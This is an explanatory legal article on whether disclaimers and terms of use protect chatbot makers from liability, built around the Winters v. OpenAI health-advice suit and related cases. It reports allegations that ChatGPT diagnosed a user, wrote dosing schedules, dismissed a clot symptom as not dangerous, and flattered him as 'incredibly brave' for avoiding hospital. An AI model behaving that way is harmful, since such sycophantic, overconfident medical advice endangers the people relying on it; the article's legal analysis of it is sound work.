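# Whether disclaimers and warnings can discharge liability for harmful chatbot advice

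## The question and the law behind it

A disclaimer is a statement by which a maker tries to limit its liability. Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots rely heavily on disclaimers, telling users that answers may be wrong and that a chatbot cannot replace a doctor or a lawyer. When someone follows bad advice and is harmed, the company will cite its disclaimer in its defense. How far the disclaimer protects the company depends mostly on tort law, the rules on when one person must pay for another's injury. Contract and consumer law play a smaller part. In the United States, tort law is largely state law. Judges developed most of it case by case, for products such as trucks, drugs and power tools, and must now apply it to chatbots.

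One lawsuit raises almost every part of the question. On July 22, 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). According to Quartz, The New York Times described it as apparently the first suit to allege that AI-generated health advice directly harmed someone who had asked a chatbot medical questions. A Texas couple had already sued OpenAI in May over their son's fatal overdose, so whether Winters's suit is the first depends on how narrowly one defines the category.

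### What Winters alleges

The facts so far are only allegations, and the plaintiff's lawyers selected them. They come from the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, which draws on several hundred messages and quotes some of them.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. He asked about geography, politics and the Bible, and sometimes, in general terms, about two conditions he had, a bacterial overgrowth of the small intestine and chronic prostatitis. On October 16, 2024, he asked why the top of his thigh tended to go numb. ChatGPT's answer, which nobody complains about, listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention, and added that it was "important to consult a healthcare provider".

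The answers changed in February 2025, when Winters asked ChatGPT about the result of a prostate blood test. It interpreted the number without sending him to a physician and offered to help with a treatment plan. His lawyers say that from then on, the exchanges contained fewer disclaimers the longer they ran. On March 4, ChatGPT wrote a morning, midday and evening dosing schedule for two supplements. The lawyers allege that the advice to see a professional eventually "disappeared", and include a graph of its frequency against his use of the chatbot.

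Their own account shows ChatGPT still referring Winters to medical professionals in June, so "disappeared" is too strong. On June 4, after a sudden dizzy spell, Winters asked whether he might have Parkinson's disease. ChatGPT mentioned a neurologist in passing, then gave its own analysis. On June 8, another spell forced him to abandon a sermon, and an emergency crew examined him and judged him stable. When he asked about drugs for the dizziness, ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia (a fault in the nerves that regulate blood pressure and heart rate) and listed medications that could help "with a skilled provider". The same answer gave him a reason to ignore that referral by suggesting that he would probably recover without medication and was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend".

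By then ChatGPT had also written him a personalised recovery plan. It endorsed staying in a recliner and attributed his dizziness to his nervous system recalibrating. On June 10, too dizzy to walk, he crawled to the bathroom, then sent a photograph from the floor and asked how to get back to his chair. ChatGPT described how to scoot there. When he said that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT praised his choice as "incredibly brave". About two weeks before the emergency, another answer suggested that his condition would count as serious only after eight to ten more episodes.

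On the morning of July 13, 2025, Winters called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. Hospital staff found a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs. He had earlier asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had told him that this was "not something dangerous". His lawyers say that exchange took place hours before the emergency, while a Reuters story that ARY News carried as *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) puts it a day before. According to the lawyers, the doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement and thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. That would make the missed symptoms more serious, but if a clot caused the dizzy spell of June 4, it formed before ChatGPT endorsed the recliner.

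### The warning claim and OpenAI's reply

The lawyers identify only one piece of fixed text on the screen, what they call a "small, meager label" that read, "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." They argue that a careful company would have clearly restricted use of the chatbot for medical advice, prominently disclosed how inaccurate that advice could be and what might follow from acting on it, and explicitly warned users not to substitute it for a professional's. They say OpenAI did none of this.

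The October 2024 answer is a problem for the plaintiffs because it did refer Winters to a provider. Their better argument is that the disclaimers within the answers dwindled as his questions became more dangerous, leaving a label that mentions neither medicine nor injury. This could be a failure to warn or a fault in the chatbot's design. *AI in Health Care*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, treats it as an alleged design flaw, but a plaintiff can plead the same fact both ways.

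OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded through the press, saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should not use it in place of medical care, diagnosis or treatment. According to Quartz, Pusateri noted that the company's terms of service address this limitation and said that newer versions are better at recognising when a user needs professional help. In a story ARY News carried, Pusateri added that treating chatbots as the whole explanation for people's medical decisions "oversimplifies" the problem and could keep useful tools from patients.

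A statement to reporters in 2026 could not have warned Winters in 2025, so the reply rests on the terms. But according to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI did not bar users from seeking personalised medical advice without a licensed professional until it revised its usage policies on October 29, 2025, three months after the embolism.

Winters brings eight claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each in both negligence and strict liability, and another accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Besides damages, he wants a court order that would make ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help, refuse requests for diagnosis or treatment, and carry fuller warnings. Two passages in the pleading appear to be left over from earlier suits. The paragraph on what ordinary consumers expect describes a chatbot that encourages delusions in a mental health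 crisis, which is not what happened here, and another passage seeks damages for "successors-in-interest" although Winters is alive.

### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused harm. Negligence concerns the defendant's conduct, so in this part of the complaint Winters's lawyers focus on decisions. They allege, for instance, that Altman cut months of safety testing to speed up the launch of GPT-4o, and that a reasonable company would have tested thoroughly and built "hard stops" into conversations about medical care.

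Strict liability depends on the condition of the product instead. Its classic American statement is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1960s summary of judge-made law. Under that section, anyone in the business of selling a product is liable for physical harm if the product reaches the user in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user". The seller is liable even after taking "all possible care", and even to someone who never bought the product or made any contract with the seller. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open torts casebook, prints the text and notes that the vast majority of states have adopted it. Because the duty exists whether or not the parties agreed to anything, a company cannot assume that disclaimers in its terms of use limit that duty.

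Strict does not mean automatic. As Open Casebook points out, the plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage, and the rule turns on the word "defective". Its example is a driver who ploughs into a bicycle shop in a car with, as far as anyone can tell, nothing wrong with it. The shop's owners have suffered a loss, but they have no product claim against the carmaker. A user who comes to harm after talking to a chatbot has to identify what was wrong with the chatbot. (Strict liability also presupposes a product, and as The Next Web observed in *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot is one.)

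### Three kinds of defect

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, sorts defects into three categories.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. The Texas Supreme Court applied this definition in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007, reprinted by CALI). Tiburicio Ledesma's three-month-old pickup lurched, and he hit two parked cars. He blamed the rear axle assembly, while Ford said the assembly broke in the crash. A jury awarded him $215,380. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked jurors only whether the truck was unreasonably dangerous. They also had to find that it deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output". Without that requirement, the court reasoned, jurors might find fault with the design of every such truck while believing they had found a defect in one.

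The manufacturing defect category fits chatbots poorly. Winters describes a problem with how GPT-4o behaved in general, and he pleads no manufacturing defect. A plaintiff could perhaps argue that an answer that violates the maker's written rules for the model departs from its intended output, but that would stretch a test courts developed for physical products.

A design defect is a danger built into every unit. Under the Third Restatement, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Winters's lawyers base their alternative design on an existing feature of ChatGPT. They write that the chatbot already refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics and ends the exchange, so OpenAI could have made it do the same in a medical crisis. Recognising a blood clot from a user's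 description is much harder than recognising a lyric, so the argument will need expert evidence that such a design was feasible.

The third category, inadequate instructions or warnings, is worded similarly. A product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and their omission leaves the product not reasonably safe.

Only the definition of a manufacturing defect contains the phrase about all possible care. The other two definitions depend on what would have been reasonable, which brings them close to negligence. California's rule on warnings, as Winters's lawyers state it, similarly requires a maker to warn of dangers that were known or knowable given the science of the time. The strict claim still differs from negligence because it concerns what the product lacked rather than what a careful company would have done. In most chatbot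 cases, though, the same documents and experts will serve for both claims.

These definitions come from the Restatements, which don't have the force of statute, so a court may decline to follow them. The American Law Institute (2025), the private body that writes the Restatements, addresses them mainly to courts and phrases them as a judge would when announcing the law. A library guide from Brooklyn Law School classes them as commentary that many courts find highly persuasive. Winters has sued in California, where the state Supreme Court resisted the words "unreasonably dangerous" in section 402A, as Green recalls in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*.

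Courts disagree about how to decide whether a product's design is defective. Keating's *Is The Third Restatement of Design Defect A Defective Product?* describes the law that the Institute set out to restate as sharply divided between two tests. The consumer expectations test asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect, and the risk-utility test weighs the danger of a design against its benefits and the cost of changing it. According to Winters's complaint, a plaintiff in California can win on either test, and he invokes both. The Institute presents the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* as superseding section 402A, but a state whose courts adopted the older section keeps it until its own judges or legislators change the rule. Courts in different states can therefore apply different law to the same disclaimer on the same chatbot.

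### Three jobs for a disclaimer

A disclaimer can enter a case like this in three ways, and companies often run them together in a single paragraph of text.

A disclaimer can be a waiver, a contract term by which the user gives up or caps a claim in advance. A waiver determines who bears the loss but doesn't make the chatbot's answer any less dangerous. It works only if the user agreed to it and a court will enforce it.

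A disclaimer can be a no-reliance statement, which tells the user not to act on an answer without checking it or taking professional advice. If it works, an answer such as "stay in the recliner" is understood as a suggestion to raise with a doctor. A user who simply followed it will then struggle to show that doing so was reasonable.

A notice can also be a warning, which tells a person about a danger so that they can avoid it. Because a warning is meant to prevent injury, its adequacy under the Third Restatement depends on whether better wording would have reduced the risk. A warning therefore protects nobody if nobody reads it, whereas a waiver may bind someone who never read it.

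Suppose a shortened form of Pusateri's statement had been on Winters's screen throughout: "ChatGPT is not a doctor; do not use it in place of medical care." This is a respectable no-reliance statement because it is plain and makes clear how to treat the answers that follow, although a dosing schedule in the next message would undercut it. It fails as a waiver because it mentions no claim and does not require the user's agreement. It is a weak warning because it includes nothing about the risk that a confident answer may explain away the symptoms of a clot, or about which symptoms require going to a hospital. It would have given Winters nothing to act on as he lay on the floor on June 10. He might even have thought he was complying with it, since he had seen several doctors over the years and an emergency crew had examined him two days earlier.

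## Is a chatbot's answer a product, a service or speech?

Most American law on when a warning protects a maker comes from cases about drugs, medical devices and machines. Those cases apply directly to a claim against OpenAI only if ChatGPT, or some feature of it, is a product. If ChatGPT is a service, an injured user has to prove negligence, and a judge may draw on the product cases but does not have to follow them. If its answers are protected speech, a claim may fail before the court considers the disclaimer.

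The classification also affects whether a maker needs a disclaimer. The maker of a product has a duty to warn of its dangers, so an on-screen disclaimer has to work as a warning. A book publisher generally has no such duty. In the leading American case, the court rejected injured readers' argument that the publisher should have printed a disclaimer.

### The argument for calling a chatbot a product

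The argument has four premises:

1. Strict liability covers goods sold commercially and anything sufficiently like them.
2. Companies distribute chatbots, and people use them, in much the same way as goods.
3. The reasons for imposing strict liability on goods apply to chatbots too.
4. The injury came from a defect in the chatbot, not from an idea it conveyed.

The first premise is fairly safe. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if the context of their distribution and use is "sufficiently analogous" to that of tangible property. Services do not count. Section 402A of the Second Restatement gives examples of products, such as a car, a chair and an insecticide, but no definition.

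Whether a chatbot is a product or a service remains open. OpenAI releases the same model to everyone who signs up, and users can neither inspect it nor bargain over it, which resembles mass production. But it also resembles a service, because the company runs the model on its own computers, changes it when it likes, and generates each answer for one person. OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). California trial judges, whose rulings don't bind other judges, have reached different results on other software. One found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". Another, in a tentative ruling in *Argast v. Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), let a claim over the Uber app go forward because the judge had to accept, at that stage, the plaintiffs'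 allegation that the app was a product.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), Judge Joseph Sneed gave the usual reasons for strict liability: businesses can best bear the cost of the accidents their products cause, liability encourages prevention, and injured people find fault hard to prove. These reasons apply to chatbots, especially the last. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writing in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a generative system chooses certain words or makes an occasional mistake. If the developer can't explain an error, a patient has little chance of tracing it to someone's carelessness. But this opacity also makes a design claim harder to prove, because the plaintiff needs evidence that a particular change would have prevented the error.

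The fourth premise is the most difficult, and the older cases about dangerous information mostly turn on it.

### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

In 1988, the two enthusiasts in *Winter* relied on descriptions in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam.

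Sneed separated the physical book, which may be a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. He feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing ideas. The readers proposed a narrower rule covering only how-to books for inherently dangerous activities, but Sneed thought that line unworkable because ideas of all kinds lead people to act.

The readers had a better argument based on aeronautical charts, which several courts had already held to be products. In *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981), an airliner had crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. Jeppesen's chart showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings that appeared to share a scale, although one covered fifteen miles and the other three. The written figures were correct, but the layout was misleading. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit went further and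 upheld a verdict against Jeppesen over the information itself, because the chart accurately showed a defective government landing procedure.

Sneed distinguished the charts from the mushroom guide by calling them "highly technical tools". He compared a chart to a compass and the guide to a book on how to use one. He added that software that fails to produce the result for which it was designed might fall into the same category as the compass. That remark was not necessary to the decision, but plaintiffs suing software companies can cite it to argue that software is a product.

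The most useful chart case for Winters is probably *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), in which a chart omitted the highest land near a landing site. The trial judge thought that strict liability applied only to physically dangerous objects, but the California Court of Appeal reversed. That court's decisions bind the trial judge in Winters's case. *Winter* also applied California law, but it was decided by a federal court, and state judges can decline to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

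The cases on printed medical advice favor OpenAI. Sneed cited cases involving a nursing student who treated herself with a constipation remedy from a textbook, a reader who died of complications from a diet described in a book, and a contraceptive pamphlet that contained a misstatement. The claims against the publishers all failed.

### What a personalised medical answer resembles

A book gives general descriptions that readers must apply themselves. The mushroom hunters had to compare what they found with what they read. If they had instead sent a photograph to a chatbot and it had replied that the mushroom was safe, they would have received an identification of that particular mushroom, which is closer to a compass reading. Winters was in a similar position when he described tenderness in his groin and ChatGPT told him it was not dangerous.

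The comparison with charts has limits. A chart depicts measured facts that a surveyor can check, but many medical questions have no single right answer, and ChatGPT's replies to Winters mixed facts with encouragement and spiritual reassurance. It is also hard to say what result a general-purpose chatbot was "designed" to produce. OpenAI will cite its statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor as evidence that diagnosis was never the purpose. Winters will point to the dosing schedule and the offer to help with a treatment plan.

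A chatbot's answer can also be compared to a consultation with a doctor, since both give advice about one person's symptoms. The law treats the consultation as a service, and patients who sue over bad advice generally have to prove negligence.

A personalised answer therefore looks more like a chart or a consultation than a book. A court's choice between the two will probably depend on whether it focuses on how the company supplies the chatbot, which is the same for everyone, or on what the user receives, which is different each time.

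*Winter* is also a weak precedent for excusing chatbot makers from any duty to warn. The readers wanted Putnam to warn either that the book was incomplete and not fully reliable, or that the publisher had not checked it. Judge Sneed wrote that Putnam could not know what to say in the first warning without investigating the text, which it had no duty to do, and that the second was unnecessary because a publisher does not guarantee accuracy. OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers and can test how often the model misses an emergency, so it can find out what to warn about without investigating someone else's work.

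### How a Florida court divided the chatbot in two

The most important ruling on a chatbot so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of conversation with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service.

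Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that courts generally do not count ideas, words or images as products. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned such content, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design. Garcia alleged that it did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway cited a Florida case about the Lyft app, which had allegedly distracted a driver. The plaintiff in that case also blamed the app itself rather than any idea it conveyed.

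The line is easy to apply to an age check, which is separate from anything a character writes, but much harder to apply to medical advice. Winters's complaints about the missing hard stop and the dwindling referrals concern how the system behaves over time, which fits Conway's idea of design. His complaint about the groin answer concerns what one message said. But both kinds of behaviour come from the same trained model and whatever instructions and filters OpenAI adds to it.

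Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". If that is enough to make a design claim, almost any wrong answer would qualify, since a differently trained model might not have given it, and the exception for ideas would disappear. If training does not count as design, Winters could sue over the missing emergency stop but not over the model's poor medical judgement. A workable middle course would count as design whatever a maker can measure and change across many conversations, such as how often the model sends users with symptoms of a clot to hospital. An isolated mistaken sentence would remain expression. No court has to adopt that test, but it would give experts something to examine. It would also fit recent rulings in which, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), courts ask whether a design behaves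 like something product liability law already regulates.

Conway let the failure-to-warn claim proceed as well. The defendants had objected that Garcia did not describe a habit of reading software warnings, but Conway knew of no authority requiring Garcia to do so. Google also remained in the case as the alleged maker of a component. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, point to the allegation that Google contributed intellectual property and technology to the app's development. On that theory, a company that supplies a model for someone else's medical chatbot could also face a product claim.

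The ruling came at an early stage, when Conway had to take the allegations as true. She refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, so judges elsewhere may follow it if they find it persuasive.

### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It compared its characters to those in video games and argued that users had a right to receive their words. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she found that the defendants had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech, and said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they are. The free-speech group FIRE, which filed a brief supporting an immediate appeal, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia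 v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some merit, because readers can receive ideas from a text whoever or whatever wrote it. Conway left the question open, and another court could decide it differently after hearing a fuller argument.

Even a ruling that chatbot answers are speech would not end a case like Winters's. Doctors give advice in words and still pay damages when that advice is negligent. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court treated malpractice claims as a traditional and permissible form of regulation. It would be harder for a plaintiff to argue that a company should pay damages for words without any fault, the idea that troubled Sneed. The First Amendment is therefore a greater threat to strict liability claims than to negligence claims.

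Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Social media companies have often relied on it when users post harmful material. A chatbot's maker has a weaker case, because a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information also counts as its provider. ChatGPT composed Winters's recovery plan, and no other user had posted it. OpenAI could still argue that the underlying text came from third parties, and the argument would be strongest where an answer closely reproduces someone else's web page.

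National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) considers the defence very unlikely to succeed, citing plaintiffs' success in suing social media companies over design features rather than posts. Chatbot plaintiffs could use the same strategy, but they may not need it if the company's own model wrote the harmful words.

### The pending cases

The largest group of chatbot suits is in California. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a request, which OpenAI supported, to coordinate twelve suits against the company as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. His February 3 order paused the cases and barred further challenges to the pleadings until a coordination trial judge took over. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the order did not address the merits.

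On October 14, 2026, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco and expected them to join the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the organisation's earlier suits were already part of it. The original twelve cases mostly concern suicide, delusions and emotional dependence, so a ruling on an issue such as ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users would help Winters only in part. It could support his complaint that ChatGPT praised him for staying home, but it would not settle whether a false statement about a blood clot is a product defect.

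Federal judges may reach some of these questions first. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* in favour of the California proceeding. The suit blames ChatGPT for the suicide of a man who had killed his mother. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. This reasoning suggests that a warning about one danger of a chatbot will not automatically cover another. Seeborg was deciding only where the case should proceed, not whether ChatGPT is a product. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's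 Crimes* reports that the company denies it could have known the gunman's plans or had any duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

The social media litigation has gone further, and it shows that a plaintiff can win without establishing that software is a product. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and had failed to warn adequately. The plaintiff, a young woman, blamed the platforms' design for damaging her mental health. Her case belonged to a coordinated proceeding in Los Angeles Superior Court, where Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims in *Social Media Cases* (2023) but let a claim for ordinary negligence proceed. The plaintiffs then tried a count called "Non-Product Negligent Failure to Warn". Kuhl rejected the first version in a March 2024 ruling in *Social Media Cases*, but allowed them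 to rewrite it.

The verdict binds no other court, and a feed that keeps a teenager scrolling is very different from a wrong answer about a symptom. But lawyers for chatbot users can now cite a case in which a jury found liability for software design based on negligence, without strict liability.

### Ordinary negligence

If Winters's product claims fail, his next argument is that OpenAI did not take reasonable care. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code generally makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Judges can make exceptions, and OpenAI will want one like Sneed's for publishers. Sneed based his exception on the publisher's role, however, and noted that a publisher can take on a duty to investigate. His example was *Good Housekeeping*, which examined a product, gave it a seal of approval and then had to answer for its defects. A chatbot company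 that tests its medical answers and advertises the results looks more like the magazine than like Putnam.

Conway found a duty in *Garcia* more directly. Under Florida law, someone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has to take precautions. Conway found it sufficient that Garcia had alleged the defendants knew the dangers of the app before releasing it.

Negligence law also has an established rule on false information. Under section 311 of the Second Restatement, a person who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm to someone who acts on it in reasonable reliance. The carelessness can lie in failing to check the information or in the manner of communicating it. The rule does not require a product, so it fits a chatbot that sounds more certain than it should. But the reliance must be reasonable, and the maker will argue that nobody who had read its disclaimer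 could reasonably rely on the answer.

The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 can also challenge misleading marketing without proving that ChatGPT is a product. Bernard and Hendrix say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded promises of safety, and the examples of harm include dangerous medical advice. The suits also allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". If proven, this would weaken the company's defence that users should have known to check its answers.

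### Practising medicine without a licence

Winters's remaining option is to borrow a standard of care from a statute. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, set out in section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes the defendant was careless if they broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it protects. Section 2052 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes it an offence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a person's condition without a medical licence. Winters's complaint describes ChatGPT doing something very like this when it attributed his dizziness to dysautonomia.

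Plaintiffs have used the technique in chatbot cases. Conway let Garcia rely on a Florida statute against the sexual exploitation of children. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* counts four California suits that rely on the criminal ban on assisting suicide. The *Lyons* complaint accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence.

The licensing version has two weaknesses. A court first has to accept that OpenAI "diagnoses" people when its model generates text about their symptoms. If it does, OpenAI can reply that the lack of a licence did not cause the injury, since a licensed doctor can give the same bad advice. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), about a patient paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor, and held that the lack of a licence was not in itself evidence of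 negligence. The legislature later changed that rule. Winters would still do well to prove that the advice fell below a competent doctor's standard, so the statute adds less to the claim than it seems to.

Section 4999.9 of the same code, which applies specifically to AI, prohibits terms or phrases in an AI system's advertising or operation that imply that a licensed human professional is providing its health advice. It took effect in January 2026, after Winters's embolism, so it can help later plaintiffs more than it helps him. A clear statement that ChatGPT is software and not a doctor does much to satisfy section 4999.9, but it is a weak defence under section 2052, which covers diagnosing as well as pretending to be a doctor.

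These statutes also make it risky for OpenAI to insist that ChatGPT is a service. New York's courts decided in 1967 that a book on avoiding probate did not amount to practising law without a licence, because the author was addressing the public at large and had no relationship with any particular reader. A chatbot differs from that book when it remembers a user's test results and writes a plan for that user's body. The more OpenAI stresses that each answer is an individual service, the more the answer resembles the consultations that licensing laws regulate.

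## Terms of use that waive or limit liability

OpenAI's terms of use contain a waiver, under which users give up or cap some claims in advance. To defeat a lawsuit with it, the company would have to establish that:

1. the user agreed to the waiver;
2. the waiver covers this kind of claim;
3. it binds the person suing, who may not be the user; and
4. public policy allows a court to enforce it.

If a chatbot is a product and the harm is bodily injury, a court will usually refuse to enforce the waiver on public policy grounds. The other conditions matter more when the court treats the chatbot as a service or when the user has lost only money.

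### What the terms contain

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect for American users on January 1, 2026, combine a waiver with a no-reliance statement. In a passage printed in capitals, users accept that "any use of outputs from our service is at your sole risk" and agree not to rely on answers "as a substitute for professional advice". OpenAI also excludes liability for "indirect, incidental, special, consequential, or exemplary damages" and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, which would be $240 for someone who paid $20 a month throughout that period.

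Both limits apply "only to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". This phrase lets OpenAI use the same terms in every state without working out where the cap is valid. Users have to work that out themselves, and some will assume they have no claim worth bringing.

The terms also forbid using an answer that relates to a person for any purpose with a "legal or material impact on that person", and give medical decisions as an example. Read literally, this would forbid Winters to use ChatGPT's answer about his symptoms to decide whether to see a doctor. But the clause refers to making decisions "about them", which suggests OpenAI had employers, lenders and insurers in mind. Courts generally resolve ambiguity in a standard contract against the company that wrote it.

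Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses similar language. An archived version of its consumer terms tells users not to rely on answers "without independently confirming their accuracy". It also warns that wrong answers may seem accurate because they are detailed and specific, which is more useful than any warning in OpenAI's terms. Anthropic forbids users to rely on its services to buy or sell securities. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks online terms, Anthropic caps its liability at the greater of $100 and six months' payments.

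By contrast, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the UK, do not cap its liability to consumers. OpenAI promises them "reasonable skill and care", accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when they signed up, and lets them sue in their local courts. The $100 cap appears only in an addendum on business use. The chatbot is the same, so the terms presumably differ because of what European law allows.

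### The October 2025 change

OpenAI's terms require users to follow its separate usage policies. A revision of those policies on October 29, 2025 prohibited using ChatGPT to provide "tailored advice that requires a license," such as legal or medical advice, unless a suitably qualified professional took part.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) explained that this did not ban ChatGPT from giving legal advice, although some lawyers celebrated it as a ban. ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behaviour. Karan Singhal, the company's head of health AI, also denied that the rule was new, writing on X that "this is not a new change to our terms" (quoted in Kanchwala, *No change in our terms*, 2025).

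Winters's lawyers, by contrast, date the restriction to the October revision. OpenAI's earlier policies did contain a similar rule, but in a part addressed to developers who build on its models. The revision moved the rule into a single list that applies to everyone, so it was new to ordinary users.

The rule is a weak defence against someone in Winters's position, even leaving aside that his embolism came three months before it. It prohibits the "provision" of tailored advice, but when a person asks about his own symptoms, ChatGPT is the one providing the advice. OpenAI did not change the model, so ChatGPT went on offering what the policy prohibits. A plaintiff's lawyer will argue that the company recognised a danger and changed only its policy.

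Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government saw the revision as an attempt to shift responsibility to users. One of them, Oliver Roberts, doubted that anyone could yet know whether it would work, but thought it might help OpenAI countersue a user for breaking the terms. A breach could also support an argument that the user misused the chatbot.

### Agreement and scope

Terms of use can bind a user who never opened them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit required the website to give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and the user to do something that unambiguously shows agreement. Ticking a box beside a link to the terms is normally enough. OpenAI's statement that people agree "by using our Services" is not enough on its own, because a user who has seen no notice does not know that typing a question means accepting a contract.

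In *Sellers v. JustAnswer* (2021), the California Court of Appeal refused to hold customers to terms that the company had linked in small print near a payment button. JustAnswer sold answers from doctors, lawyers and other experts, so its customers were in much the same position as people who ask a chatbot for advice. The outcome for OpenAI would depend on what the sign-up screen looked like when the user joined. OpenAI's case would be weaker against someone who borrowed a friend's account.

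Minors have stronger grounds than adults for escaping terms of use. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 and requires those under 18 to have a parent's permission. Section 6710 of California's Family Code lets a minor cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if the minor has died, the heirs can cancel. The minor has to give up the whole contract, so continuing to use the account would undermine the argument. California courts enforce some waivers that parents sign for their children, such as those for school activities. But permission to open an account is much less than a signed release of the child's injury claims, and other states are less willing to let parents sign such claims away.

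Even a user who plainly agreed to the terms may have a claim that the waiver does not cover. California courts expect a waiver of liability for a company's own negligence to be clear. OpenAI's liability section does not mention negligence, injury or death. The losses it lists are commercial, such as profits, goodwill and data, and the cap applies to liability "under these terms", which a plaintiff can read as covering breach of contract but not a tort. The "sole risk" clause is broader but no more explicit. OpenAI could fix this by adding a sentence that expressly waives negligence claims, including those for death, but that would be bad publicity.

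### Relatives and third parties

After a user's death, relatives may have two claims. The first is the claim the user could have brought, which passes to the estate along with any valid waiver. The second is for wrongful death and compensates relatives for their own loss. The user cannot sign this second claim away directly, but California courts have allowed companies to use the dead person's waiver as a defence to it. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a young man had signed a release before a scuba course on which he died. The court reasoned that if he had validly excused the organisers from taking care, they had committed no wrong for which his family could sue. A waiver can therefore block a wrongful death claim by relatives who never saw it, but only if it would also have blocked the user's own claim.

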